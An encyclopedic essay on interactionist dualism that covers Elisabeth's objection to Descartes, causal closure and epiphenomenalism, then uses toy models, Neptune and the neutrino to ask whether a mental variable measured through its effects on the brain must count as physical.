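# Interactionist dualism and the problem of mental quantities that act on the brain

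## What interactionist dualism says and the argument against it

Interactionist dualism, or interactionism, is the view that mental things or properties are not physical and that mind and brain cause changes in each other. It is one answer to the mind–body problem, the question of how thoughts, feelings and sensations relate to the body. Dualists of all kinds are a minority among philosophers. The 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* (2003) cites a 2020 survey in which 22 per cent of the professional philosophers who replied accepted or leaned towards dualism about consciousness. In the same survey, 51 per cent favoured materialism and 8 per cent favoured panpsychism, the view that even the simplest matter has some trace of mind.

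A simple objection to interactionism, often made in passing, is that if a mental variable affects brain variables, someone could measure it through those effects. It would then look like one more physical quantity, and there would seem to be no reason to call it non-physical.

### The positions, and a hand in hot water

Someone rests a hand in a basin of water that is slowly heating up. The hand begins to hurt, the pain grows, and the person pulls the hand out. (The heating is slow because the spinal cord starts the quickest withdrawals, such as from a hot stove, before the person feels anything.) Interactionist dualists and their opponents agree that heat excites nerve endings in the skin, signals travel up to the brain, activity spreads there, signals travel back down, and muscles in the arm contract, but they disagree about where the pain fits into this process.

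Physicalists hold that everything concrete is physical or is determined by physical facts. On their view the pain is part of that brain activity, or is fully determined by it, so how it moves the hand is no puzzle. Dualists deny this. Substance dualists hold that the mind is a separate thing, usually one that could exist by itself, and that the pain is a state of that thing. Property dualists hold that there is only one thing, the brain, and that it has non-physical mental properties as well as physical ones such as mass and temperature. Property dualism is the more respectable of the two in recent philosophy, largely because Frank Jackson, David Chalmers and Jaegwon Kim defended versions of it between 1982 and 2005, although Jackson later became a materialist.

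A dualist of either kind still has to decide whether the pain affects the brain. Interactionists hold that the heated skin causes the pain by way of the brain, and that the pain then acts on the brain and helps to bring the hand out of the water. Epiphenomenalists agree that brain events cause mental events, but deny that mental events cause anything physical. On their view, the person really is in pain, but the hand would have come out of the water without it.

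Causal closure is the principle that every physical event that has a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause. It pushes people towards epiphenomenalism, or out of dualism altogether. The principle allows for events that happen by pure chance. It also has to be applied moment by moment, because otherwise an interactionist could count the hot water as a sufficient physical cause of the withdrawal, with the pain as a link in the chain. Closure threatens interactionism only if it implies that the physical state just before the motor neurons fire is already enough to make them fire. *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness* (Mørch, 2023) sets out the standard argument from closure. If closure holds, conscious states affect behaviour, and behaviour does not regularly have two sufficient causes at once, then conscious states are physical. Interactionists reject closure, whose main support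 is that physiologists have found no sign of non-physical forces at work in the body.

### From Elisabeth's question to a newer one

Descartes held that the mind thinks and has no extension, meaning that it takes up no space, while the body is extended and does not think. He argued that because their natures are so different, either could exist without the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *René Descartes* traces the interaction problem that philosophers still debate to this argument. He nevertheless thought that the two act on each other, and that they do so in the pineal gland, a small organ deep in the brain.

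Descartes's contemporaries saw the difficulty at once. *The 'Scandal' of Cartesian Interactionism* quotes Pierre Gassendi, who wrote one of the sets of objections to the *Meditations* and asked in May 1641 how the "union and apparent intermingling" of mind and body could occur in something incorporeal. Two years later, Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia raised a sharper version in a letter to Descartes. She reasoned that a body moves because something pushes it, and that how it moves depends on the manner of the push or on the surface of the thing pushing. Pushing requires contact and a surface requires extension, but contact seemed to her impossible for an immaterial thing, and Descartes had denied that the soul is extended.

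Descartes compared the soul's action on the body to heaviness, which draws a stone downwards without touching it. He also told Elisabeth that the notion of the union of soul and body is primitive, so nobody can explain it through anything else. She answered that she would find it easier to grant the soul matter and extension than to grant an immaterial thing the power to move a body.

The objection that mind and body are too unlike to interact has lost most of its force. It depends on the idea that all causes work like billiard balls. Hume pointed out that even with billiard balls we see one event follow another but never see what connects them. If he is right, the mind is no more puzzling as a cause than anything else. Mills (1997), in *Interactionism and Physicality*, grants the crude form of the objection "only antiquarian interest". Physics also has examples of unlike things that interact.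 Anastopoulos (2020), in *Mind-body interaction and modern physics*, points to general relativity, in which matter and the geometry of spacetime act on each other, although matter carries energy and geometry is the structure that clocks and rods measure. Some versions of the objection survive. Mørch describes one in which causing something means transferring energy, and energy is what physical things are made of, so a mind that received any would become partly physical. A dualist can dispute both the claim about causation and the claim about energy.

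Elisabeth asked how an immaterial soul could move a body, and said in effect that if it does, she would sooner call it material. That remark has held up better than her question, and the newer argument starts from it. Its proponents suppose that mind and matter do interact, and ask why the mind is then not part of physics. The usual reply to Elisabeth doesn't answer this argument and may even make it harder to answer. If causation requires only that one thing regularly influences another, the mind can easily be a cause, but in the same way that a magnetic field is.

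### Quantities, states and laws of motion

The newer argument uses three notions from physics. A quantity is a feature that has values, such as length, electric charge or the firing rate of a neuron. The state variables of a system are a set of quantities whose values at one moment specify everything about the system that affects what it does next. Anastopoulos gives the textbook example of a particle moving along a line. Its position and momentum (mass times velocity) are enough, because every other fact about the particle at that moment, such as its energy, can be calculated from them. A law of motion is a rule that takes the current state and gives the state a moment later or, where chance plays a part, the probabilities of the possible later states.

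A toy model shows how the hand in hot water fits this mould. Let *s* be the activity of brain cells that register the heat, *b* the activity of the motor cells that drive the arm, and *m* the intensity of the pain. An interactionist might write two laws:

*db/dt = f(b, s) + g·m*

*dm/dt = h·s − k·m*

The left-hand sides are the rates at which *b* and *m* change. The function *f* stands for everything ordinary neuroscience would include, and *k* sets how fast the pain fades once the heat has gone. The term *g·m* is a coupling, the part of a law of motion through which one variable changes another. Here the pain drives the motor cells. The term *h·s* is a coupling from brain to pain. The equations are only an illustration, since a real brain would need an enormous number of variables and nobody knows what the mental part would look like. Anastopoulos, who builds a general framework for theories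 of this kind, admits that its mental side is largely unknown.

The model is crude, but it distinguishes the three positions. Interactionists hold that *g* and *h* are both nonzero and that *m* is a separate variable. Epiphenomenalists hold that *h* is nonzero but *g* is zero. Physicalists hold that there is no separate *m*. On their view, "pain" names some pattern in the brain variables, and the second equation, if true, follows from the laws of the brain. Interactionism conflicts with closure because, if *g* is nonzero and *m* is not physical, *s* and *b* together do not determine what the motor cells will do next.

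### The argument in five steps

The objection turns up more often as an aside than as a worked-out argument. Mills wrote of its central idea, that whatever moves matter is itself physical, that it "commands wide casual allegiance", and caught both Jerry Fodor and Daniel Dennett asserting it without argument. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. If mind and brain act on each other, then the laws that govern brain variables contain a mental variable.
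2. That variable is then measurable through its effects on the brain.
3. Whatever is measurable and acts on matter belongs to the physical universe.
4. A dualist who denies this needs a definition that separates mental quantities from non-mental ones.
5. Without such a definition, the dualist's view is untestable or adds nothing.

Step 1 is conceptual. It spells out what interactionists already believe, so no experiment bears on it, though experiments do bear on whether the brain's laws contain such a variable. The blog post *interactionism and nomic complexity* (2016) makes the same point about particles: if interactionism is true, then properties such as mass, charge and spin cannot by themselves determine how particles move, and the laws must also include conscious properties.

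The argument still applies if, as a dualist might object, pains and thoughts have no numerical values. Anastopoulos builds the framework from statements with probabilities attached, such as "Mary has a RED experience at some time" after someone brings a red rose into the room, and a law can include a variable with two values, yes and no, as well as one with a scale. A more serious reply is that the mind acts by no rule, not even a statistical one. Some believers in free will may want this, but interactionism does not require it. Mørch notes that the laws connecting mind and brain could even be deterministic.

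Step 2 makes the argument at least partly empirical. In principle, someone who knew *f* and *g* could observe *s* and *b*, see how far the motor cells depart from what *f* predicts, and work out *m* from the difference. Whether anyone could do this with a living brain depends on how strong the coupling is, how noisy the cells are, and whether some other unknown influence could produce the same departure.

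Step 3, the inclusion step, moves from "it acts on physical things" to "it is physical". This step is also conceptual, since it concerns what the word "physical" covers, and its defenders support it in different ways. *Quantum Information and the Mind-Body Problem* (2021) defines an entity as physical if and only if it can interact with another entity, so a mind that interacts with a body is physical. *A quasi-materialist, quasi-dualist solution to the mind-body problem* relies instead on the premise that the physical world is explanatorily closed, which it would not be if something non-physical affected it. A definition can be stipulated without evidence, so a dualist can decline it, and Mills, who reconstructs this step with care, argues that the step fails. The closure premise would be a real discovery if true, but an interactionist has already denied it.

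Causal closure does not appear in any of the five steps, but it follows if the objector treats the inclusion step as true by definition. If *m* drives the motor cells, then by step 3 it is physical, so the motor cells have a sufficient physical cause after all. Closure would be true whatever anyone found acting on the brain. The objector therefore cannot use the inclusion step in this form and also present closure as a finding from a century of physiology.

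Step 4 is also conceptual, and it shifts the burden to the dualist. The dualist cannot define "mental" as "non-physical", because whether the variable is physical is the point in dispute. The dualist needs to identify a feature that the intensity of a pain has and an electric charge lacks. Most dualists today would point to phenomenal quality, which is what an experience is like for whoever has it.

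Step 5 is consistent with step 2 because the variable could be measurable even if no measurement could show that it is non-physical. Suppose researchers found the extra term *g·m* in the brain. A dualist would call it a mental quantity and a physicalist would call it a new physical one, but both would write the same equations and expect the same readings. The variable's existence could be tested like any other scientific claim, but its being non-physical would make no difference to the results. In that sense, the dualist's part of the theory looks untestable. Whether it explains something the equations leave unexplained is a conceptual question.

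The charge should not be extended to all of interactionism. David Lewis, a physicalist, called the common man's dualism "a worthy opponent, daring to face empirical refutation", in a passage that Koksvik (2006) uses as an epigraph to *In Defence of Interactionism*. Lewis expected the refutation to come, which makes sense only if evidence could count against the view.

### How epiphenomenalists escape, and what they pay

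Epiphenomenalists deny the premise of step 1, so they are not led to step 2. In their view *g* is zero, so pain does not appear in the laws that govern the brain variables. The brain still produces pain according to a law, but *m* has no effects by which an instrument could detect it.

The first problem with this view is that it conflicts with common sense. The person in the example would say that the hand came out because it hurt, but the view implies that this is false. Mørch reports that Fodor thought it would be "the end of the world" if wanting, itching and believing did not cause what we take them to cause. Epiphenomenalists tend to answer that an unwelcome view can still be true.

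The appeal to evolution is weaker than it seems. William James asked why mental states should have evolved if they do nothing. Jackson replied that evolution produces many by-products: a polar bear's coat is heavy because it is warm, and the weight does the bear no good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a warm coat is almost bound to be heavy, whereas nothing in the physics of the brain explains why pain accompanies it. If pain does nothing, it is also odd that it accompanies scalding and not eating. But on this point, Mørch notes, interactionists have a similar problem, because they need a law on which pain causes avoidance and not pursuit, and they cannot explain why that law holds either.

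A worse problem concerns what people say and know about their own pains. Saying "that hurts" consists of moving the mouth and throat, so on this view the pain does not cause a person to say it. Chalmers replies that a judgement about one's own experience need not be caused by the experience, because the experience is part of the judgement. That may solve the problem for the judgement, but not for the spoken report, which would be the same if there were no pain.

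Other people's pains also become harder to know about. We ordinarily take a stranger's cry to be caused by pain, but for an epiphenomenalist the cry already has a complete physical explanation. This matters to ethics when we ask which beings have experiences that count. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness* (2014) considers a property dualist who cares only about felt sentience.

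Some dualists accept closure but hold that pain still causes movement. On this view, called overdetermination and defended by Mills, the pain and the brain state are each sufficient to move the hand, like two bullets that strike a victim at the same moment. The hand moves exactly as the brain alone would have moved it, so the measurement in step 2 would not detect any effect of the pain. Most philosophers object to the coincidence this requires, since the laws that lead from pain to movement would have to match the laws of the brain in every case, and no one has explained why they should.

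## How a mental quantity could be measured through its effects on the brain

A model small enough to work by hand shows how someone could carry out the measurement in step 2 of the argument, and what the observer has to know beforehand. Let *p* be the activity of some group of brain cells and *m*, as before, the intensity of a pain. Time moves in steps, and the next value of each variable depends on the present values of both:

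*p(t+1) = 0.9·p(t) + 0.1·m(t)*

*m(t+1) = 0.8·m(t) + 0.2·p(t)*

At each step the cells keep nine tenths of their activity and gain a tenth of the pain's value. The pain keeps four fifths of its value and gains a fifth of the cells' activity. These numbers are arbitrary, but Anastopoulos builds the general law for a deterministic mind–brain system from the same four parts: the change ordinary physics produces in the physical variables, the change the mental variables add to it, the change the mental variables undergo on their own, and the change the physical variables add to that.

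### Recovering the pain from the brain cells

Suppose that *p* starts at 1 and *m* at 2. Then *p* takes the values 1, 1.1, 1.17 and 1.219 and keeps rising towards 4/3, while *m* falls towards the same value. An observer records *p* and has no access to *m*, but knows that the cells, left to themselves, would keep nine tenths of their activity at each step. The observer can therefore compare each recorded value of *p* with the value expected without *m*.

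| Step | *p* now | *p* expected next | *p* observed next | Unexplained part | Inferred *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 1.17 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 1.053 | 1.219 | 0.166 | 1.66 |

The last column is the unexplained part divided by 0.1, the strength of the coupling. An observer who did not know this strength would still have the series 0.2, 0.18, 0.166, which gives the pain in a different unit.

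Some dualists would object to calling this a measurement. Dimitrijević (2024) argues in *On the probabilistic character of irreducible mental causation* that our instruments can measure only physical quantities, because their design rests on the laws of physics. But the paper also compares the mind to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts the molecules of a gas by letting fast ones into one half of a box and slow ones into the other. An observer who knows nothing of the demon sees that the speeds are oddly distributed, adds a hidden parameter to the law to account for this, and can work out at least roughly how the parameter relates to the state of the gas. The instruments register only molecules, and the observer infers the parameter from them, as most measurement requires; we infer temperature, for example, from the length of a column of liquid in a thermometer.

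A more serious difficulty is how the observer could learn the 0.9. One way would be to study brain tissue without a mind. Anastopoulos requires that in any theory of this kind, the physical probabilities return to those of known physics when no mental processes occur, so the observer might get the figure from a brain under deep anaesthesia, although anaesthetics also change the cells.

Stimulating the cells would be better. If the experimenter raises *p* by 1 in a random half of the trials, *p* will on average be 0.9 higher in those trials than in the others one step later, because the pain has not yet had time to respond. After two steps the difference will be 0.83. The cells alone would have kept 0.81 of the added activity, and the other 0.02 comes from the brain's effect on the pain and the pain's effect back on the brain. This works only if the stimulus acts on the cells and not directly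 on the pain.

Real neurons are also noisy. In the model, a random change of 0.05 in *p* shifts the inferred value of *m* by 0.5, a quarter of its starting value, so the observer would have to average over many trials. Weaker coupling would require more trials.

### Removing the pain from the law

Someone who distrusts hidden variables can get rid of *m* altogether. The first equation, moved one step forward, gives *p(t+2) = 0.9·p(t+1) + 0.1·m(t+1)*. The second equation replaces *m(t+1)* with *0.8·m(t) + 0.2·p(t)*. That leaves a term in *m(t)*, but the first equation also implies that *0.1·m(t)* equals *p(t+1) − 0.9·p(t)*. Putting this in and collecting terms gives

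*p(t+2) = 1.7·p(t+1) − 0.7·p(t)*

Pain no longer appears in the law, but the predictions are the same: 1.7 × 1.1 − 0.7 × 1 is 1.17, and the next step gives 1.219. A scientist who had never thought about minds could find this law in the recordings and use it to predict *p* perfectly.

The drawback is that the brain variable now depends on its own past. Suppose that *p* is 1.1 in two people, and that one step earlier it was 1 in the first person and 1.2 in the second. The law gives 1.17 for the first person's next value and 1.03 for the second's. The two have the same brain activity now but will differ a moment later. In the original model, they will differ because the first person's pain is 1.8 and the second's is 0.4.

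Physicists and engineers know this effect well, because they often have to describe a system of which they can see only a part. Ma, Wang and E (2018), in *Model Reduction with Memory and the Machine Learning of Dynamical Systems*, work through the simplest case, which is two linear equations with one variable eliminated. Their result, carried over to the present model, is

*p(t+1) = 0.9·p(t) + 0.02·[p(t−1) + 0.8·p(t−2) + 0.64·p(t−3) + …] + 0.1·0.8ᵗ·m(0)*

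where the bracket runs back to the first reading. The middle term is a memory. Its coefficient, 0.02, is the product of the two couplings, because past brain activity can influence the present here only by first raising the pain. The last term is what remains of the pain at the start. Ma and colleagues treat a term of this sort as noise, since someone who sees only *p* has no way of knowing it in advance. Wang, Benner and Heiland (2026), in *Partial Observation of Linear Systems with the Mori-Zwanzig Formalism*, point out that such an equation, though exact, is not yet a model of the observed variables alone, because the hidden starting value is still in it. The two-step law avoids this by using one more reading of *p* in its place.

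The past can also substitute for hidden variables in much more complex systems. Ma and colleagues simulated an equation for chaotic waves in full detail and then kept only the coarse features. They trained a neural network to predict the effect of the discarded detail from the last twenty time steps of the coarse features, and its error was about 1 per cent.

Being able to write a law for *p* without a mental variable therefore doesn't show that the brain needs no such variable. The present value of *p* still doesn't determine the next one, so the rewritten law does not restore causal closure, at least in the moment-by-moment form that threatens interactionism. Taken at face value, the law has the past acting directly on the present, across the gap in time, and the recordings don't rule this out. But when a charged battery looks just like a flat one, we assume that something in the charged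 battery is different now, not that last night's charging is acting directly on this morning's torch.

The missing variable need not be mental. Wang and colleagues apply their method to a weight on a spring whose position is visible but whose velocity is not. The law for the position alone contains a memory term and a term for the starting velocity, just as the law for *p* contains a memory term and a term for the starting pain. A memory term in the brain's behaviour would show that the list of state variables is incomplete, and most neuroscientists would first look for a slow chemical process to explain it.

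### What recordings cannot settle

If the coupling from pain to brain is zero, as epiphenomenalists hold, *p* takes the values 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729, and the observer finds nothing to explain. The pain meanwhile falls from 2 to 1.8 to 1.62, but the observer cannot see this. The same problem arises in biology. *Structural Identifiability of Compartmental Models* (Meshkat and Shiu, 2025) reviews models that follow a substance as it moves between, for example, the blood and the organs. If no path leads from a compartment to the place where the experimenter takes readings, the experimenter cannot determine the rates at which the substance leaves that compartment, even from perfect readings.

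If the coupling from brain to pain is zero but the coupling from pain to brain is not, *p* takes the values 1, 1.1, 1.15 and 1.163, and the observer recovers pain values of 2, 1.6 and 1.28. The memory term is zero, so only the contribution of the initial pain remains, and it shrinks at each step. The observer can therefore measure pain with only one coupling, provided that it runs from mind to brain.

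With both couplings at work, readings of *p* still cannot reveal the scale of *m*. If *m* is made ten times larger, so that it starts at 20, its effect on *p* ten times weaker, at 0.01, and the brain's effect on it ten times stronger, at 2, every value of *p* stays the same. Only the product of the couplings shows in *p*, and that product is still 0.02. *Identifiable Representation and Model Learning for Latent Dynamic Systems* (2024) proves a similar result, that the hidden states of a linear system with a single input can be identified only up to scaling. This is a minor limitation, since it means only that the unit of pain is a convention, as the degree is for temperature.

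An observer who does not know the 0.9 and cannot stimulate the cells is worse off. Passive recordings yield two numbers, 1.7 and 0.7, which depend on three unknowns: the share of activity that the cells keep, the share that the pain keeps, and the product of the couplings. Many models therefore fit the recordings. In one of them, the cells keep all their activity, and the pain starts at 1, shrinks to 0.7 of its value at each step and receives nothing from the brain. With the coupling from pain to brain still at 0.1, *p* again runs 1, 1.1, 1.17, 1.219, so this observer could not tell whether the brain affects the mind at all. Someone who wrongly believed that the cells keep 0.8 of their activity would infer a pain of 3, 2.9 and 2.83, and would find a simple law that fits those values too. *Echo State Networks as State-Space Models* (2025) describes the general problem: models with hidden states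 have many equivalent versions whose inputs and outputs are indistinguishable.

Meshkat and Shiu give an example with seven rates in which the data fix one rate and three combinations of the other six, but not those six individually. They say modellers handle this by taking some values as known, rescaling the variables, simplifying the model, or measuring something else as well.

None of these remedies would reveal what kind of thing *m* is, including whether it is physical. The observer can learn how fast it fades, when it is high, and how strongly it interacts with the brain, but a hormone with the same coefficients would produce the same recordings. Anastopoulos makes a related argument about colours against physicalism. If experiences do not appear in a physical theory, then swapping the labels RED and GREEN changes none of its predictions, and physics cannot explain why a red rose goes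 with one experience and not the other. The argument also applies to theories in which experiences do appear, because swapping the labels together with their couplings leaves everything the brain does unchanged.

### Neptune and the neutrino

Astronomers found Neptune by this kind of inference. By the 1840s they knew that Uranus was straying from its calculated path. Kent (2011), in *The curious aftermath of Neptune's discovery*, describes how John Couch Adams in Cambridge, from 1843, and Urbain Le Verrier in France, from 1845, attributed the deviations to the pull of an unseen planet and used them to calculate its position. On the night of 23 September 1846, Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest searched from Berlin using Le Verrier's figures and found the planet in less than an hour. According to Sky & Telescope's *Secret Documents Rewrite the Discovery of Neptune*, it lay only 1° from Le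 Verrier's predicted position, whereas Adams's predictions had ranged over as much as 20°.

The predicted position was right, but the orbit was wrong. Both men had needed to assume a distance for the planet, and they took it from a rule of thumb about how the planets are spaced. The American astronomer Sears Cook Walker found that a French observer had recorded Neptune in 1795 without recognising it, and used the old sighting to calculate a different, nearly circular orbit. In March 1847 the Harvard mathematician Benjamin Peirce announced that Neptune was not the planet the two men had calculated and that its discovery was a "happy accident". Peirce was right about the orbit, but "accident" is too strong. A heavy planet far away can pull on Uranus about as hard as a lighter one closer in, so the deviations in Uranus's motion indicated the planet's direction better than its distance or mass.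 There is a similar trade-off between the size of *m* and the strength of its coupling.

Le Verrier tried the same method on Mercury, whose orbit also drifts slightly. In 1859 he attributed the drift to unseen matter near the Sun, and astronomers spent decades looking for a planet there without finding one. In 1915 Einstein explained the drift without any unseen matter, using a new theory of gravity. The error was in the known part of the law, as it is for the observer who uses 0.8 where the cells keep 0.9. Anyone who found an unexplained residue in the brain would have to take this possibility seriously, because neuroscientists understand neurons far less well than astronomers understood orbits.

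The neutrino is perhaps a closer parallel, because for a long time the only evidence for it was missing energy. In one kind of radioactive decay, a nucleus emits an electron. If nothing else came out, the electron would always carry the same energy, but physicists found that its energy varied and was nearly always too low. Niels Bohr was prepared to accept that energy is not strictly conserved in such decays. In December 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed that an unseen neutral particle carries off the rest. Until 1956, a sceptic could fairly have said that "neutrino" was only a name for the missing energy. That year Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected the particles coming from a nuclear reactor in South Carolina. A few of them struck protons in tanks of water, and each hit produced two flashes of light a few microseconds apart.

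Researchers detected both Neptune and the neutrino through an effect other than the one that had first led people to suspect they existed. Galle and d'Arrest saw Neptune's light, and Cowan and Reines saw flashes in a tank far from the decaying nuclei. An interactionist would want to detect *m* through a second effect too.

### Asking the person

The obvious effect to measure is what people say they feel. Psychophysics, the study of how the strength of a sensation depends on the physical stimulus, goes back to a book Gustav Fechner published in 1860. In its experiments, people say which of two plates is hotter, adjust one light until it looks twice as bright as another, or rate a pain from 0 to 10.

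Such ratings can be informative even if nobody can put the feeling itself into words. Kleiner (2019), in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, builds on this point, which comes from Moritz Schlick and David Chalmers. People can convey that one pain is stronger than another, or that orange is more like red than like blue, although they cannot convey what red is like. Kleiner adds that we have no reasonable way to establish that two people share certain aspects of experience. One person's 8 may feel like another's 5. Ratings are therefore most useful for comparing one person's experiences with each other. They give an order and perhaps rough proportions, but no unit that holds for everybody.

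Suppose that the person in the model rates their pain by sliding a pointer along a scale while the observer records *p*, and that the ratings are 8, then 7.2, then about 6.6. These are four times the inferred values of *m*. They also fall while *p* rises, so the person isn't simply reporting the activity of those cells. If the match held over hundreds of trials, with both hot and cold water, and if a painkiller lowered the ratings and the unexplained part of *p* together, it would be hard to deny that the inferred variable is related to felt pain. There would be no reason to expect a hormone with no bearing on feeling, or an error in the 0.9, to match the ratings.

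The two methods also complement each other, since the recordings show what the variable does and the ratings are the only evidence that anyone is feeling anything. Together they could even settle the unit of pain for that person. If the unit is one point on the rating scale, the coupling from pain to brain is 0.025 and the coupling from brain to pain is 0.8.

However, a report is itself something the brain does, whether the person slides a pointer or says "eight". On the interactionist view, the pain acts on the motor cells too, so the rating is another measurement of *m* through its effects on the brain. But the rating could match the inferred pain even if the pain had no direct effect on the report. The cells that control the pointer might receive signals from the cells that the observer is recording, and compute ten times the latest value of *p* minus nine times the value before it. That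 is the observer's own formula for *m*, so the pointer would agree with the inferred pain, one step late. A physicalist would also expect the match, and would explain it by an unrecorded process in the brain that drives both the recorded cells and the pointer.

So agreement between recordings and ratings would support the claim that *m* is the intensity of the pain, but not the claim that the pain is non-physical. Even to support the first claim, we must assume that sincere reports follow feelings. Physicalists who study pain assume this too, so it gives neither side an advantage. Anastopoulos also relies on it, since the experiment to check that the rose gives Mary an experience of red involves showing her a rose or a green pepper many times and asking which colour she sees.

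A dualist can reply that the person in pain needs no report. That person could watch a screen that shows the inferred value of *m* as it changes, and check whether the curve falls as they feel the pain ease. This is probably the best evidence anyone could have that the curve shows felt pain. The comparison can still be wrong, because it takes attention and memory, which depend on the brain. The evidence is also hard to share, because the person would have to speak or write to tell anyone else that the curve was right, and everyone else would have only another report.

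## Is everything that acts on matter physical?

Suppose an observer infers a variable *m* from recordings of a person's brain cells, its values match what the person says about their pain, and nobody doubts that it drives the cells. The objector then takes the inclusion step, arguing that *m* is physical because it acts on physical things, and that interactionists have therefore found new physics rather than a non-physical mind.

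### Who takes the step

Philosophers have mostly addressed this question in passing. Mills points to two who answered yes without giving an argument. Fodor wrote in 1987 that "Whatever has causal powers is ipso facto material", and Dennett wrote in 1991 that "Anything that can move a physical thing is itself a physical thing".

In a passage on the same page, quoted by Collins in *Modern Physics and the Energy Conservation Objection to Mind-Body Dualism*, Dennett asks where a non-physical mind would get the energy to move matter. If the conservation of energy rules out pushes from non-physical things, then no such push ever happens, but it doesn't follow that anything that did push matter would be physical.

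The physicist Sean Carroll's challenge to dualism doesn't assume that everything that acts on matter is physical, though he can sound as if he assumes it. In *Big Picture Part Three*, a blog post about his 2016 book *The Big Picture*, Carroll updates Elisabeth's question by asking how an immaterial soul would change the equation of the Core Theory, which is the standard model of particle physics together with gravity in its weak-field form. A later post, Preposterous Universe's *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)*, starts from the claim that physicists completely know the laws underlying everyday life, and presents non-physicalists with a dilemma. According to Why Evolution Is True's *Sean M. Carroll shows that panpsychism is unlikely and unnecessary* (2021), they must say either that mental aspects of the world change the known laws or that they have no influence on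 how matter behaves. On this framing, someone who chooses the first option is still a non-physicalist. Carroll rejects that option because he thinks there is no such change to the laws, not because he thinks the change would be physical.

One example in that discussion shows why the inclusion step appeals to people who know some physics. If electrons could be "happy" or "sad", physicists would have to count the two moods when calculating how electrons scatter, just as they count the two states of an electron's spin, and the predicted rates would then be wrong. The calculation depends on how many states there are, regardless of whether any of them feels like anything, so a mood would enter the equations in the same way as spin.

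The step is true by definition in *Quantum Information and the Mind-Body Problem*, where "interaction" means a correlated exchange of information. A mind that knew its body was in the shower, or could get the body to turn on the hot tap, would exchange information with it and so be physical. The paper concedes that this conclusion changes nothing about what minds and bodies are like and has merely moved "the linguistic goal posts". It defends the definition as useful, but the definition covers too much. Two ghosts who talked only to each other would count as physical, even if no physicist's instrument could ever register them. Mills describes a similar possibility, in which mental events follow their own laws and never interact with anything that physics studies. Most people would want to be able to call such events nonphysical.

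Georgiev (2023), in *Causal potency of consciousness in the physical world*, argues that physics should cover everything that exists, so we have to define minds as physical and expect some present or future physical theory to describe their effects. This argument doesn't depend on minds acting on matter, since it would make even the epiphenomenalists' pains, which have no effects, physical. Georgiev also objects that a non-physical mind would be subject to no physical laws, and that nobody could derive its effects on the physical world. But the toy model of the hand in hot water has a law that contains both *m* and the activity of the motor cells, and anyone can derive the effects of the pain from it. If a "physical law" is one that contains only physical variables, interactionists deny that the pain needs one in order to have effects. If it is any law with a physical variable in it, the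 pain already obeys one. Georgiev's own theory, which identifies the mind with the quantum state of the brain, is a substantive claim about what minds are, and it doesn't follow from the decision to call them physical.

Dennett's rule has the odd consequence that pain can become physical without any change in how it feels or what it consists of, if it consists of anything. Dualists can call pain non-physical if *g*, the coupling from pain to motor cells, is exactly zero, but not if *g* is a millionth. A defender might reply that "physical" works like "neighbour", which depends on where someone lives and not on what they are made of. But then calling pain physical doesn't tell us what kind of thing pain is, and a dualist can agree to it without giving anything up.

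### The argument from an ideal physics

Mills builds a proper argument for the step out of two papers, one by Tim Crane and Hugh Mellor (1990) and one by Noam Chomsky (1995). Neither paper set out to defend physicalism. Crane and Mellor wanted to show that it has no clear definition on which it is both true and worth asserting. If "physical" means whatever today's physics covers, then the next new particle won't be physical, which is absurd. If it means whatever an ideal physics would cover, nobody can say in advance what that includes, and if minds move matter it will include minds. (Philosophers call this choice Hempel's dilemma.)

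Chomsky reached a similar conclusion from the history of physics. Newton's contemporaries attacked gravity as mysterious because it did not fit their picture of the world as a machine. Physicists have since accepted fields of force, curved space and much else that would have shocked those critics more. Chomsky argued that anyone who calls all of this materialist must be using the word to mean whatever science happens to construct.

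Mills thinks that this goes too far. To count Newton as a materialist we need only say that the picture includes whatever *physics* constructs, which is narrower than whatever science constructs. Nor does a word lose its meaning because people come to apply it to new things. Biologists of an earlier age might not have accepted viruses as living, but that doesn't show that nobody has a concept of a living thing. (Biologists still argue about viruses, which if anything helps Mills, since people can hardly argue about whether something is alive without some idea of what being alive is.) What Mills takes from the history is that, time after time, people have ended up calling physical whatever physics has accepted. That suggests an argument:

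1. Anything of a type that ideal physics sanctions is physical.
2. Anything that acts on physical things is of a type that ideal physics sanctions.
3. So anything that acts on physical things is physical.

Each line is meant to be true because of what its words mean, so interactionism would contradict itself. If Descartes had been right that the soul moves the pineal gland, ideal physics would have had to include the soul, and he would have been wrong to call the soul nonphysical.

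Mills deliberately defines "sanctions" broadly. Physics sanctions a type if it invokes that type outright, or if everything of that type consists wholly of things whose types physics sanctions. Chairs qualify in the second way, because physics never invokes them but does invoke the things they are made of. A pain that was not made of anything else could not qualify in the second way, so ideal physics would have to invoke it outright to sanction it.

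It isn't obvious that ideal physics would have to include every cause. Mills points out that physics needs only enough causes to explain what happens, so if a brain state and a pain are each sufficient to move the hand, it could leave out the pain. The two-step law for the brain cells also leaves out the pain, which is another reason for doubt. But an ideal physics should presumably also explain why two brains with the same activity now can soon diverge, and it would probably need *m* to do so. Mills doesn't pursue the doubt about including every cause, and instead attacks the claim that whatever ideal physics sanctions is physical.

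### Mercury, numbers and God

An animal may behave strangely because it has mercury poisoning. A complete biology would have to mention mercury, but that would not make mercury biological. Mills says that chemistry, meteorology and psychology also have to mention things outside their own subjects. So the inclusion step cannot rest on a general principle that whatever a complete science must mention belongs to its subject. It needs a reason specific to physics.

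*m* differs from mercury in one respect. Biologists can describe what mercury does to nerve cells and leave chemists to describe how mercury itself behaves. The model of pain has a second equation, for how the pain rises and fades, and someone has to supply it. If physicists had to do so, *m* would look much more like part of physics than mercury looks like part of biology. A dualist could answer that psychologists would supply the equation, since they have been measuring the strength of sensations since Fechner, and that physicists would then rely on psychology as biologists rely on chemistry. Whoever supplies it, the discipline that studies a thing is a poor guide to what that thing is.

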